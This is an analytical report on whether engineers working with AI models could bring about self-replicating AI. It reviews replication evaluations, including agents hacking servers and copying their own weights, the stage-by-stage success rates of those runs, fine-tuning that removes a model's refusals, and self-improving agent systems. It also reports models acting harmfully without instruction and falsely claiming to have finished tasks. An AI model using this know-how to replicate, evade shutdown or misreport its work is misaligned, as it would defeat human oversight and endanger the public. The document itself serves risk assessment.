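# AI-assisted research by human engineers as a route to self-replicating AI

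## What self-replicating AI means and why it matters who builds it

Self-replicating AI is an AI system that can make working copies of itself and run them. Researchers worry most about one that could also improve itself and pay for its own computers, because nobody would have a dependable way to limit what it does or how many copies exist. Tests for such a system usually give a model a task to complete without human help. Engineers at AI companies instead give a model part of a job, correct its mistakes and take over where it fails. People and a model working together might therefore build a self-replicating system while the model alone still fails the tests. This report calls that path the assisted route.

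### Models, agents and the software around them

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. It learns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights based on examples. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers keep the file secret, while others publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.

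Building a model takes vastly more compute (the hardware, software and data centres needed to train and run models) than copying one. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) estimates that training one of the smallest available language models takes around 10²³ arithmetic operations, far beyond the budget of a university group, while copying the finished file takes almost no compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data to adapt it to a task, falls between the two.

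A model that answers one question and stops cannot copy anything. To act, it needs scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model responds with an action. The scaffolding then carries out that action, for instance by running code, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. The model and scaffolding together are called an agent. As Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, both people and the agent can inspect and edit the scaffolding from outside. To copy itself, an agent has to copy both the model's weights and the scaffolding.

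### Copying, improving and improving recursively

An AI self-replicates when it makes running copies of itself, and it can do this without improving. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which agents copied an open-weight model and its scaffolding to other machines without human help. Because a copied weight file is identical to the original, repeated copying does not make the model more capable.

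Self-improvement is a broader term, which Chen and colleagues apply wherever a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, as judged by an evaluator such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human. A model that drafts an essay, criticises the draft and rewrites it improves its output in this sense, but it doesn't copy itself or change its weights, so it starts the next essay with the same level of skill.

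Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine more intelligent than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) starts from that prediction in its account of an expert workshop on the automation of AI research. Unlike ordinary self-improvement, recursive self-improvement makes a system better at improving as well as at its tasks, a distinction that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. This process doesn't require self-replication. A company's model could design and train a better model, which designs and trains another, all on the company's own machines, with staff deciding how many copies run and where. Each generation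 would be more capable, but no model would have spread by its own action.

Writers disagree about how much of the work people can do before the process no longer counts as recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and say that this has not happened yet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it purely by its structure, as a loop in which AI helps with AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI helps more. Under this definition, engineers can take part in every cycle. The narrower definition excludes AI-assisted research by human engineers, so the structural one is more useful for asking where that route leads.

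The meaning of "self-replicating" is similarly flexible. Hintze notes that no known organism builds itself from nothing; a virus relies entirely on its host's machinery for copying. Hintze's experiments include a small, real example of the assisted route. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a 1,791-byte program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce the program's own text. A sealed software environment then prompts the tiny model and runs the text it produces to make the next generation. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest had copying errors, all of them fatal. In later experiments, some errors survived and passed to descendants, and selection among the variants improved how well they copied themselves.

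Claude wrote all the code and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results. These replicators are harmless because the largest in this part of the work had about 1.2 million weights, far too few for a useful assistant. The case is poor evidence that a person was needed, since five other leading models produced working replicators from a prompt that described little more than the environment. It does show that a researcher who wants a self-replicating system can have a model do most of the work of building it.

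### The 2023 pilot and the objection to it

The question of who does the building came up in an exchange about one of the first tests in this field. ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and now goes by the name METR, published a pilot study in 2023. In it Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

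- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffolding on new machines and make improvements to itself;
- notice that a strategy has failed and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues were concerned about what happens once copies of an AI agent multiply outside human control. Judging the risk would require considering years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could earn money, buy faster hardware, fine-tune themselves and perhaps train more advanced successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale. The agents in the pilot completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the researchers judged them far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

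They did consider human help to some extent. The definition does not require a system to steal its own weights from its developer, because the weights might already be within its reach after a leak or theft. They also warned that their results describe the particular agents they built. Someone else could make a more dangerous agent by fine-tuning the same model, writing better scaffolding or building custom tools for it.

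A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, thought this did not go far enough. The commenter tried two of the tasks. For the first, counting the dogs in a picture, ChatGPT wrote a script without any scaffolding. The commenter ran it, pasted back only the error messages, and got a reasonable count. On a task much like the second, finding the email addresses of people who had recently joined a company, a publicly available browsing agent succeeded in about twenty minutes. The commenter concluded that a moderately technical person could piece together a solution to nearly every task in the set.

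A member of the METR team answered that the study presented a method and did not claim that GPT-4 was unable to count dogs. They also defended the ban on human help, arguing that solving pieces of a task is often very different from finishing it alone, because an agent can nearly finish and then fail on something very small. Earlier versions of the method had let people fix such small problems, but the published version did not.

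The commenter replied that the important question was whether any agent could do the task with some assistance and a reasonable number of tries. An engineer might create an ARA agent by using a model to improve itself. The commenter said that what mattered was whether recursive self-improvement occurred, and that if it did, it would not be reassuring that the model had not done every step.

METR's rule suits the question of what a system could do once it is loose and has no human help. The objection is about the period before the system exists, when people may be helping a great deal. An engineer could spend months helping to build a system that then runs without help. The comment also shifts from self-replication to recursive self-improvement, and the company in the example above could have the second without the first. The objection therefore covers two possible products of assisted work: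 an agent that can survive and spread alone, and a research process that keeps producing better models while people still take part.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the objection has four premises.

1. The harm depends on such a system existing, whoever carried out each step of building it.
2. People working with a model can reach such a system at a lower level of model ability than the model would need alone.
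3. People with the means and the motive are already doing related work.
4. Tests that forbid human help do not register what people and a model can achieve together.

If all four hold, tests of autonomous ability understate the near-term risk.

The first premise rests on the reasons for worrying about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An AI that has many copies, runs for a long time and can't be switched off would be just as troublesome if a human engineer had written half the code.

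The second is a claim about division of labour. A long project fails if any essential step fails, so a model that can do nineteen steps out of twenty can finish only if someone else does the twentieth. In the dog-counting case, the person's step was just copying error messages from one window to another.

Much of the related work in the third premise is ordinary business. Toner and colleagues report that leading AI companies already use their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to help build better ones. One company employee at their workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made unaided. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy group, reads a July 2026 letter from over 1,300 employees of such companies as a claim that the companies are close to fully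 automating AI research and development. Outside the companies, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 recent papers on self-improvement and found that nearly all describe loops in which an automatic signal selects improvements and a person audits the results. Most of this work is done to build better models, but researchers such as Air and Hintze study replication itself to understand the danger.

The fourth premise is that a fully autonomous evaluation can record the same failure for a model that needs only one pasted error message to succeed and a model that cannot begin the task, because neither is allowed help. The test may still accurately measure unaided ability. But a developer or regulator who takes a failed test as reassurance about every route to self-replicating AI underestimates what the model could do with human help.

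### Earlier and likelier

"Understates near-term risk" can mean that the assisted route comes earlier than the autonomous one, or that it is more likely to end in catastrophe. People who accept the four premises often mean both, but evidence for one claim gives little support to the other.

The claim that this route comes earlier compares the date when engineers assisted by AI could build self-replicating AI with the date when AI could do so alone. Forecasts exist for the autonomous date. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for example, Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The assisted date can hardly be later, since engineers can always let the model work alone, but how much earlier it would be is an open question. If the model ability needed is *A* without people and *B* with them, and ability grows at a steady rate *r*,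 the assisted date is earlier by (*A* − *B*) / *r*.

Suppose engineers working with a model can succeed once it handles tasks one-eighth as long as those it would need to handle to succeed alone. Task length would then have to double three more times before the model could succeed without them. If it doubles about every four months, the recent pace that Anthropic cites, the assisted system arrives a year earlier than the autonomous one. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it arrives 21 months earlier, so faster progress shortens the lead. Measuring the lead requires trials of people with and without models, and data on how quickly models improve.

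A claim that self-replicating AI would cause a catastrophe has to explain what happens after the system is built. People must lose control of it, it must do damage on a vast scale, and efforts to stop it or recover must fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each of these steps needs its own argument, and that evidence for one does not automatically support the whole pathway. Engineers who build the system together with an AI model might notice trouble and halt the work, or they might supply the money, machines and access that the system could not have obtained by itself. Which is more likely depends on how closely engineers check what models produce, whether they are able to stop, and whether their employers would let them.

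An early date can still affect the odds, because it leaves less time to prepare. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and institutions can monitor and interrupt. If a system arrives a year sooner, safeguards will have had a year less to develop, although the model behind the system will also be weaker. Toner and colleagues identify two ways in which automated AI research raises risk. It reduces the time to prepare, and it reduces how much of the research people understand and control. The second could happen at any speed.

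The assisted route matters most if models stop improving at a level between *B* and *A*, because only people working with models could then build the system. In that case, the route would add to the total chance that such a system is ever built. If models pass both levels, the route would mainly lead to the system being built sooner. Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off.

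## What fully autonomous replication tests measure and what they leave out

How much sooner engineers could build self-replicating AI by working with a model depends partly on how close models already are to replicating without human help. Since 2023, researchers have measured this with fully autonomous evaluations. Scores have risen steeply, and some models can now copy themselves across a small test network. But testers supply a lot before each run and nobody may help during it, so the scores can overstate what models could do alone and understate what people could do with them.

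### The ARA threshold

The definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in the 2023 pilot lists four abilities but sets no threshold for passing. A member of ARC Evals, writing in a personal capacity, drafted one the same year. In the draft, an agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a computer to run code on, a copy of its own weights and scaffolding, and a modest sum of money. It meets the threshold if it can earn more than its upkeep costs, buy more computing power, and set up replicas with roughly the same starting resources. It must also have a plausible way of surviving attempts to shut it down.

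Nobody can safely release an agent to find out whether it gets rich and escapes the police. The draft therefore makes four assumptions, each of which puts the threshold below what real-world replication would demand:

- The agent only has to go from one copy to a few, and the draft assumes that growth continues from there.
- It only has to look capable of resisting opposition, for example by hiding its traces or by getting computing power from several kinds of supplier.
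- It has to cope with about as much change as a year normally brings, such as a stricter spam filter, but not with an internet on which every user must prove they are human.
- Where a step is too dangerous, slow or illegal to try for real, testers simulate it under favourable conditions.

These assumptions err towards alarm, since an agent could pass the test and still fail in the outside world. Safety testers should prefer that kind of error. But the assumptions only make the agent's surroundings easier, and none of them includes a human collaborator. The draft does allow the agent to hire people. In one sample task, it pays a worker to help set up a service that solves the puzzles websites use to block bots. The agent gets credit for work by people it finds, pays and instructs, but not for work by an engineer who steers it.

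### Tests of separate skills

The 2023 pilot broke the problem into twelve tasks and gave each to four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought nearly any ARA-capable agent could do, so an agent that failed most of them almost certainly lacked that capability, though one that passed them all might still have been far from having it.

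The agents completed their task in 9 of the 48 runs. All four found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open-weight model on a rented server and stealing a consenting student's login details with a fake email. Agents often planned sensibly but then got stuck repeating a failed action or invented an answer. While writing a script to restart itself after a crash, the Claude agent issued a command that would have shut down its own scaffolding if the real program had been running on that machine.

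The pilot banned human repairs during a run, but its overseers still simulated the results of actions that would have affected outsiders and fixed faults in the testers' own tools. They also rewrote the model's refusals so that it would continue, because the aim was to test what the agents could do rather than what they were willing to do. In one attempt at the fake email task, they did this ten times, or for about 6% of the agent's actions.

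The pilot also compared a pre-release version of GPT-4 with the version OpenAI launched, which had been fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless. The launched version completed four of the twelve tasks, up from one, after fairly ordinary changes that included no training aimed at replication. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole gain, because the launched version could also take in much more text at once.

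By 2025, the UK government had a much larger test of the same kind, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*. Researchers designed it by working backwards from an AI replicating across the internet to the abilities this would require. The test covers four of these abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. Its 20 groups of tasks range from signing up for a cloud computing account to managing a network of machines.

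The institute tested seven leading models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 of the 20 when limited to the hardest versions. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds in only 7% of tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. It suits an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but not one that is detected after its first mistake.

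The models did well where a website or program had clear instructions, but did badly at making lasting installations of themselves. None passed an identity check with a forged document. The institute expected such checks to keep models out of the ordinary financial system unless people helped them. A person with a bank account could remove this obstacle without knowing anything about AI.

The AI Security Institute found that on 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still weaker at installing and maintaining copies than at obtaining money and computing power. The institute claims that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate by itself. It does not infer from these scores that a model could replicate in the real world, where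 it would have to do everything in sequence without being noticed.

### Tests of the whole process

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai took the opposite approach, reporting in December 2024 that they had told agents to create a separate, running copy of themselves, without a detailed procedure or human intervention. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B in 90%, according to *resource acquisition*, an online account of the experiments. In a follow-up, 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least some of the time, including one whose model had just 14 billion weights.

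These rates are surprising given the models' difficulties with RepliBench, but the Fudan agents had an easier task. Air and colleagues point out that the agents already had access to the place where the copy would run. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark of five tasks using common command-line tools, criticises such experiments for leaving out persistence and real-world limits such as computing power and funding. The Fudan results are good evidence that a model could install its own software on a machine it was given, but they reveal little about how it would get a machine, pay for it or keep it.

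Air and colleagues' 2026 experiments included the break-in that earlier tests left out. An agent received one prompt and the address of a server that the researchers had made vulnerable. It had to find the weakness, obtain login details, copy a model and its scaffolding to the server, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, excluding runs in which the model refused. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it copied a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights.

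In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next server, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention after the first prompt.

Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that this was an immediate threat, because moving a model's hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where companies run AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. They concede that their servers had none of the usual defences. They also concede that few servers on the internet have graphics processors (the chips that usually run AI models) with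 enough memory, so an agent outside the test would have to find one it could break into. They think this search is probably the main bottleneck, and they didn't test it.

Smaller models could make suitable machines easier to find. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, from the open-weight GLM-5.2 upwards, completed simplified versions of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, though copies on such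 weak hardware might take days to double in number.

All these tests involve copying a finished file of weights. An agent without access to its weights would have to recreate itself some other way, for instance by training a new model on its own output. Hintze finds that small models can reproduce this way but judges it technically and economically infeasible for large ones at present.

### Why one weak step matters

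The small models in Zhou and Freeman's work show a common pattern, in which an agent can do most of a task and still almost never finish it. Suppose a task has ten steps and all of them must succeed. The model completes eight of the steps 95% of the time, and the other two only 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing alone is

0.95⁸ × 0.30² ≈ 0.66 × 0.09 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. If a person does the two hard steps and never fails at them, the chance is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The person has done a fifth of the steps and made success eleven times as likely.

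Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, so readers can look for weak steps in a real test. The figures below are the percentages of runs, excluding refusals, in which each of three successive Claude models reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target machine | 100% | 100% | 97% |
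| Model files found | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights copied to the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Software for running the copy started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers a request | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Opus 4.5 started the software in 26 of 37 runs but got a working answer in only 6. If a person had been able to fix that last step every time, the success rate would have been 70% instead of 16%. Three months later, Opus 4.6 reached 81% without help. On this task, the human repair would have raised the success rate about as much as the next model release did. A few dozen runs of one task cannot show how far ahead the assisted route is in general, but they suggest that a large gap in scores can close within months.

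The ten-step example often overstates the value of help. It assumes the steps are independent, but the two hard steps may require the same skill. If the model always gets both right or both wrong, its chance of finishing alone is 20% instead of 6%. The example also assumes a single try at each step, but a model that can detect its failures and try each hard step up to three times would finish about 29% of the time. Sometimes a model can also avoid a step it is bad at. In one of Air and colleagues' set-ups, 79% of runs logged in to the target with stolen credentials, but 94% took full control of it, because the server's vulnerability offered another way in.

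The person in the example is also unrealistically good. A helper has to notice which step went wrong, and the AI Security Institute found models reporting that they had finished tasks on which they had taken no action. The helper must then be able to do that step. Copying an error message is easy, but a person may do no better than the model if the weak step is inventing a better way to train models. However, a good engineer would also catch some mistakes in the eight easier steps, raising the chance of success above 66%.

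### Three gaps between a score and the risk

A low score can understate the danger if the testers did not bring out everything the model could do. Drawing out a model's abilities through prompting, scaffolding and further training, known as elicitation, takes time and skill. In two weeks of concentrated work on one model's scaffolding, the AI Security Institute raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffolding, the model could also match a moderate score from the old setup while processing about 13% as much text.

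Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolding and did no fine-tuning. When their open-weight agents broke in but failed to produce a copy, it was usually because the model's context window filled up or a file transfer took too long. Neither problem would limit the model much in better software. With more effort, testers can raise the autonomous score closer to what the model could do.

The ban on human help would leave another gap even if elicitation were perfect. The ban is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because scaffolding is itself human help given before the run begins. Air and colleagues split the work of their open-weight models between two agents so that neither would fill its context window. An engineer who restarted a single agent with a summary when its context window filled up would be doing much the same thing by hand. Most testers would accept the two-agent setup as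 elicitation but reject the restart as interference. A model that needs many different small fixes during a run will therefore score much lower than one whose failures a programmer can foresee, even if an engineer could make both succeed with an hour's work. A few tests include people, but none of the replication tests described here measures how much a helper improves the results.

The remaining gap is in measuring effects on research that no single task captures. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 engineers, and a model saves each of them four hours in a forty-hour week. The company gains 4,000 hours a week, as much as 100 more engineers would work. Whether that time went into a better training method, cleaner data or nothing useful, no replication score would change, because the model has not tried to copy itself. Tests of what models can do unaided in AI research come closer to measuring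 such effects, but they usually score one project at a time. The combined effect of many small savings would show up only in how quickly the company's models improved.

Neither better scaffolding nor adding a helper to a replication test would measure this last effect, which makes it the most serious omission for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. Elicitation and human help matter more to someone worried mainly about an agent that copies itself, because both directly affect whether such an agent would work.

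### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when the leading models all score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. The version of the Fudan experiment in which a Qwen model succeeded 90% of the time left little room for higher scores in 2024. Claude models' scores on Air and colleagues' task rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. GLM-5.2 completes Zhou and Freeman's simplified test, but so do stronger models, so the test does not distinguish between them.

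Saturation is a problem for replication tests because most of them are easier than replicating in the wild. When a model fails, the test gives some assurance that it could not replicate there. A pass removes that assurance without showing that the model could get past real defences or earn enough money to keep running. Testers then need harder tests, with guarded networks, unknown targets and runs lasting weeks. These cost more, so testers can repeat them less often, and some steps would be too dangerous to carry out at all.

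How much a helper can add also depends on how close a model already is to the maximum score. On Air and colleagues' task, a person could have added at most 84 percentage points to Opus 4.5's score, but only 19 to Opus 4.6's. A helper could also add little to a very weak model's score without doing nearly all the work. A ban on human help therefore distorts results most for models that are weak at only one or two steps. By the time models start to pass a whole task unaided, testers have already missed the period when help mattered most for that task.

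### Why testers still work without helpers

Testing models alone is still reasonable. If a skilled engineer and a model complete a task together, the engineer might have managed without the model. Measuring the model's contribution would require a second group of equally skilled people working without it, with enough people in both groups to average out their differences. In an autonomous run, the model and its scaffolding do all the work after the start, so models can be compared much more cleanly.

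Autonomous runs are also easy to repeat. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying the wording of the prompt, the weakness in the server and the scaffolding, and published their code so that others could check the results. Tests with human engineers are harder to repeat, because an engineer who had done the task once would know the answer the second time.

The strongest reason to test agents without human help is that some dangerous systems would operate without it. METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Resources let agents add copies and shutdowns remove them, so the population's growth depends on both. If each copy sets up an average of 1.1 others before it is lost, the population doubles in a little over seven generations. If the average is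 0.9, the population eventually dies out, however capable each copy is. A laboratory test can show that an agent is able to make one copy, but the average depends on how hard companies and governments work to find and shut down the others.

Whether models would try to replicate is a separate question from whether they could. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of how agents behave under threat of termination, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services they have deployed. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by late 2025. But models do sometimes act harmfully without being told to. In simulations that the AI Security Institute reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned harmful action more often than the company's earlier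 models.

Autonomous tests are informative even about a system that engineers helped to build, but some parts of them are more useful than others. A person can supply the weights, a bank account that has passed an identity check and the first few machines in a single handover. A model's failure to obtain these alone is little reassurance if someone might provide them. But each new copy would have to stay hidden, keep its access and adapt when something changed, and a few helpers could not do this work for thousands of copies. Persistence and adaptation are therefore the abilities most worth testing without human help, and the tests so far have covered them least well.

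## How engineers using a model could produce a self-replicating system, and where they could stop

An agent that cannot open a bank account or find a suitable machine could still replicate if a person gave it both. Such help is one of at least four pathways within the assisted route:

- By-product: a company uses AI to develop better general-purpose models, and one of them turns out to be able to replicate.
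- Open-weight adaptation: outside developers download a published model and extend its abilities through fine-tuning or scaffolding.
- Sponsorship: someone deliberately gives an agent the accounts, hardware or money that it cannot get alone.
- Gradual automation: a research team hands over one step of AI development after another, until people no longer make the decisions.

A project could combine these pathways. For instance, a company's model might leak, and a sponsor might then pay for its first machines. But different people could stop in each pathway, which matters because the main objection to worrying about the assisted route is that anyone helping to build a dangerous system can refuse to continue.

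### By-product: a company's next model can replicate

To replicate, an agent has to set up servers, repair faulty software and keep working through a long task. Companies train coding agents to do these things for paying customers, and could unintentionally produce an agent that can replicate. GPT-4 got better at the 2023 pilot's tasks before its launch without any training aimed at replication, which is some evidence that this can happen. The steep rise in Claude models' scores on Air and colleagues' copying task is weaker evidence, because outsiders cannot see what Anthropic trained the models to do.

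AI already does much of the work of building new models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. People still choose what to research, divide up the computing power, start the training runs and decide what to release.

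This pathway needs the most resources, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Once trained, the model would be able to replicate whether or not its makers stayed involved. But it would still run on the company's machines until someone released or stole the weights or the model copied itself to outside machines. Staff could therefore stop before training, after testing, or before connecting the model to internal systems.

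To use those chances to stop, the engineers have to notice the danger. Nobody on the project set out to build a self-replicating system, so the ability may go unnoticed unless someone tests for it. A test just before public release could come too late. Bodkin and colleagues point out that companies use their newest models internally first, and that some recent incidents involved models the public could not yet use.

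### Open-weight adaptation: outsiders extend a published model

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make the larger one. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, who could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch.

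A further round of training that rewarded compliance easily brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general ability. Adding new ability was harder. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on a separate professional-level set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, no version completed any of five simulated attacks on a network. Other methods, including training on another model's successful attempts and choosing the best of several possible actions at each step, added no more than four percentage points.

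Most of the failures came from weaknesses in carrying out long tasks of any kind and had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, and training on hacking did not fix these problems. If replication attempts fail for the same reasons, an outsider may gain more by waiting for the next published model than by fine-tuning the current one.

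Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's safety policy tracked, because the model was not close to the policy's "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Wallace and colleagues also thought more fine-tuning would add little, because the model's ordinary training had already included many software and research problems.

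OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how the models, without such training, did on three tests of self-improvement: fixing real software faults, reproducing code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, and replicating published AI research. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini still scored highest, though the gpt-oss models were only two percentage points behind o4-mini on the staff code changes.

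OpenAI therefore measured what the model could do as released, but had only an argument about what a determined outsider could add. The hacking results support that argument. But outside reviewers had recommended applying stronger scaffolding to all the evaluations, and OpenAI followed that recommendation only in part, because it expected limited further gains.

Later work suggests that scaffolding can add much more. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised an open-weight Qwen model's score from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, without changing the model's weights. A DeepSeek model given the same improved scaffolding scored 96.9%. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file, which is far easier than keeping a hidden server running for months. Even so, a released model's first scores can understate what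 outsiders will get from it.

Published models have also improved since 2025. In Air and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model copied itself without fine-tuning for the task. OpenAI's reassuring result applies to one model at one time, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold.

The published model supplies the general ability, while the developers choose the goal, collect data, write or evolve the scaffolding and judge whether a change has worked. Improving scaffolding takes programming skill and money for repeated tests. The fine-tuning that OpenAI simulated takes specialist knowledge and perhaps millions of dollars. The finished agent need not depend on its makers, because it has its own copy of the weights. An agent built on a company's private model is easier to stop, since the company can cut off the agent's access.

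### Sponsorship: someone supplies what the agent lacks

The Fudan University experiments come closest to testing sponsorship, because the researchers gave each agent a machine to copy itself onto, so it did not have to find, pay for or break into one. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, each model had only ten trials, so the difference in their success rates is five successes versus nine. BGR adds that the experiments ran on off-the-shelf graphics processors.

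A real sponsor could remove other obstacles in the same way, by passing the identity checks that models failed in the AI Security Institute's tests and by providing the graphics processors that Air and colleagues thought an agent would struggle to find. The sponsor needs money and a legal identity but almost no knowledge of AI. The agent has to do everything else, including installing its copies and keeping them working, so this pathway requires more of the model than the others do.

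A single gift can get an agent started, but the agent will keep depending on its sponsor unless its copies earn more than they cost to run. If each copy costs $1,000 a month and earns $1,200, a gift of $12,000 would start a population that could pay for its own expansion. If each copy earns only $800, the same gift would cover the shortfall of one copy for five years, but of ten copies for only six months, and the agent would stop growing when its sponsor stopped paying.

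### Gradual automation: people hand over one decision after another

Published systems already automate parts of AI development. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built to rewrite its own scaffolding. Its name refers to an older theoretical idea, the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system relies on trial and error:

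1. A selection rule picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the modified agent on coding problems.
4. If the modified agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways of reviewing their own work. Versions of the system without an archive, or in which the first agent made all the changes, did worse.

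Successors have automated more of the process. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* chooses parents by how well their descendants perform rather than by their own scores, because the agent that solves the most problems may not produce the best descendants. In Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine, before an agent edits itself, it compares its attempts at different problems, or its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same problem. This makes it easier to separate a lasting fault from a one-off mistake.

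Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further by letting agents edit the procedure that improves them. The agents first practised predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for training simulated robots. The researchers then applied the resulting improvement procedure to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced agents that scored 0.63, while the original procedure's agents scored 0. Part of that gain is unimpressive, because the starting agent scored 0 only because it didn't give answers in the required format. When the procedure could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents that began with the earlier improvements reached 0.64 and those without them reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments show an improvement procedure that transfers to a new task but, as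 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, not one that keeps speeding up.

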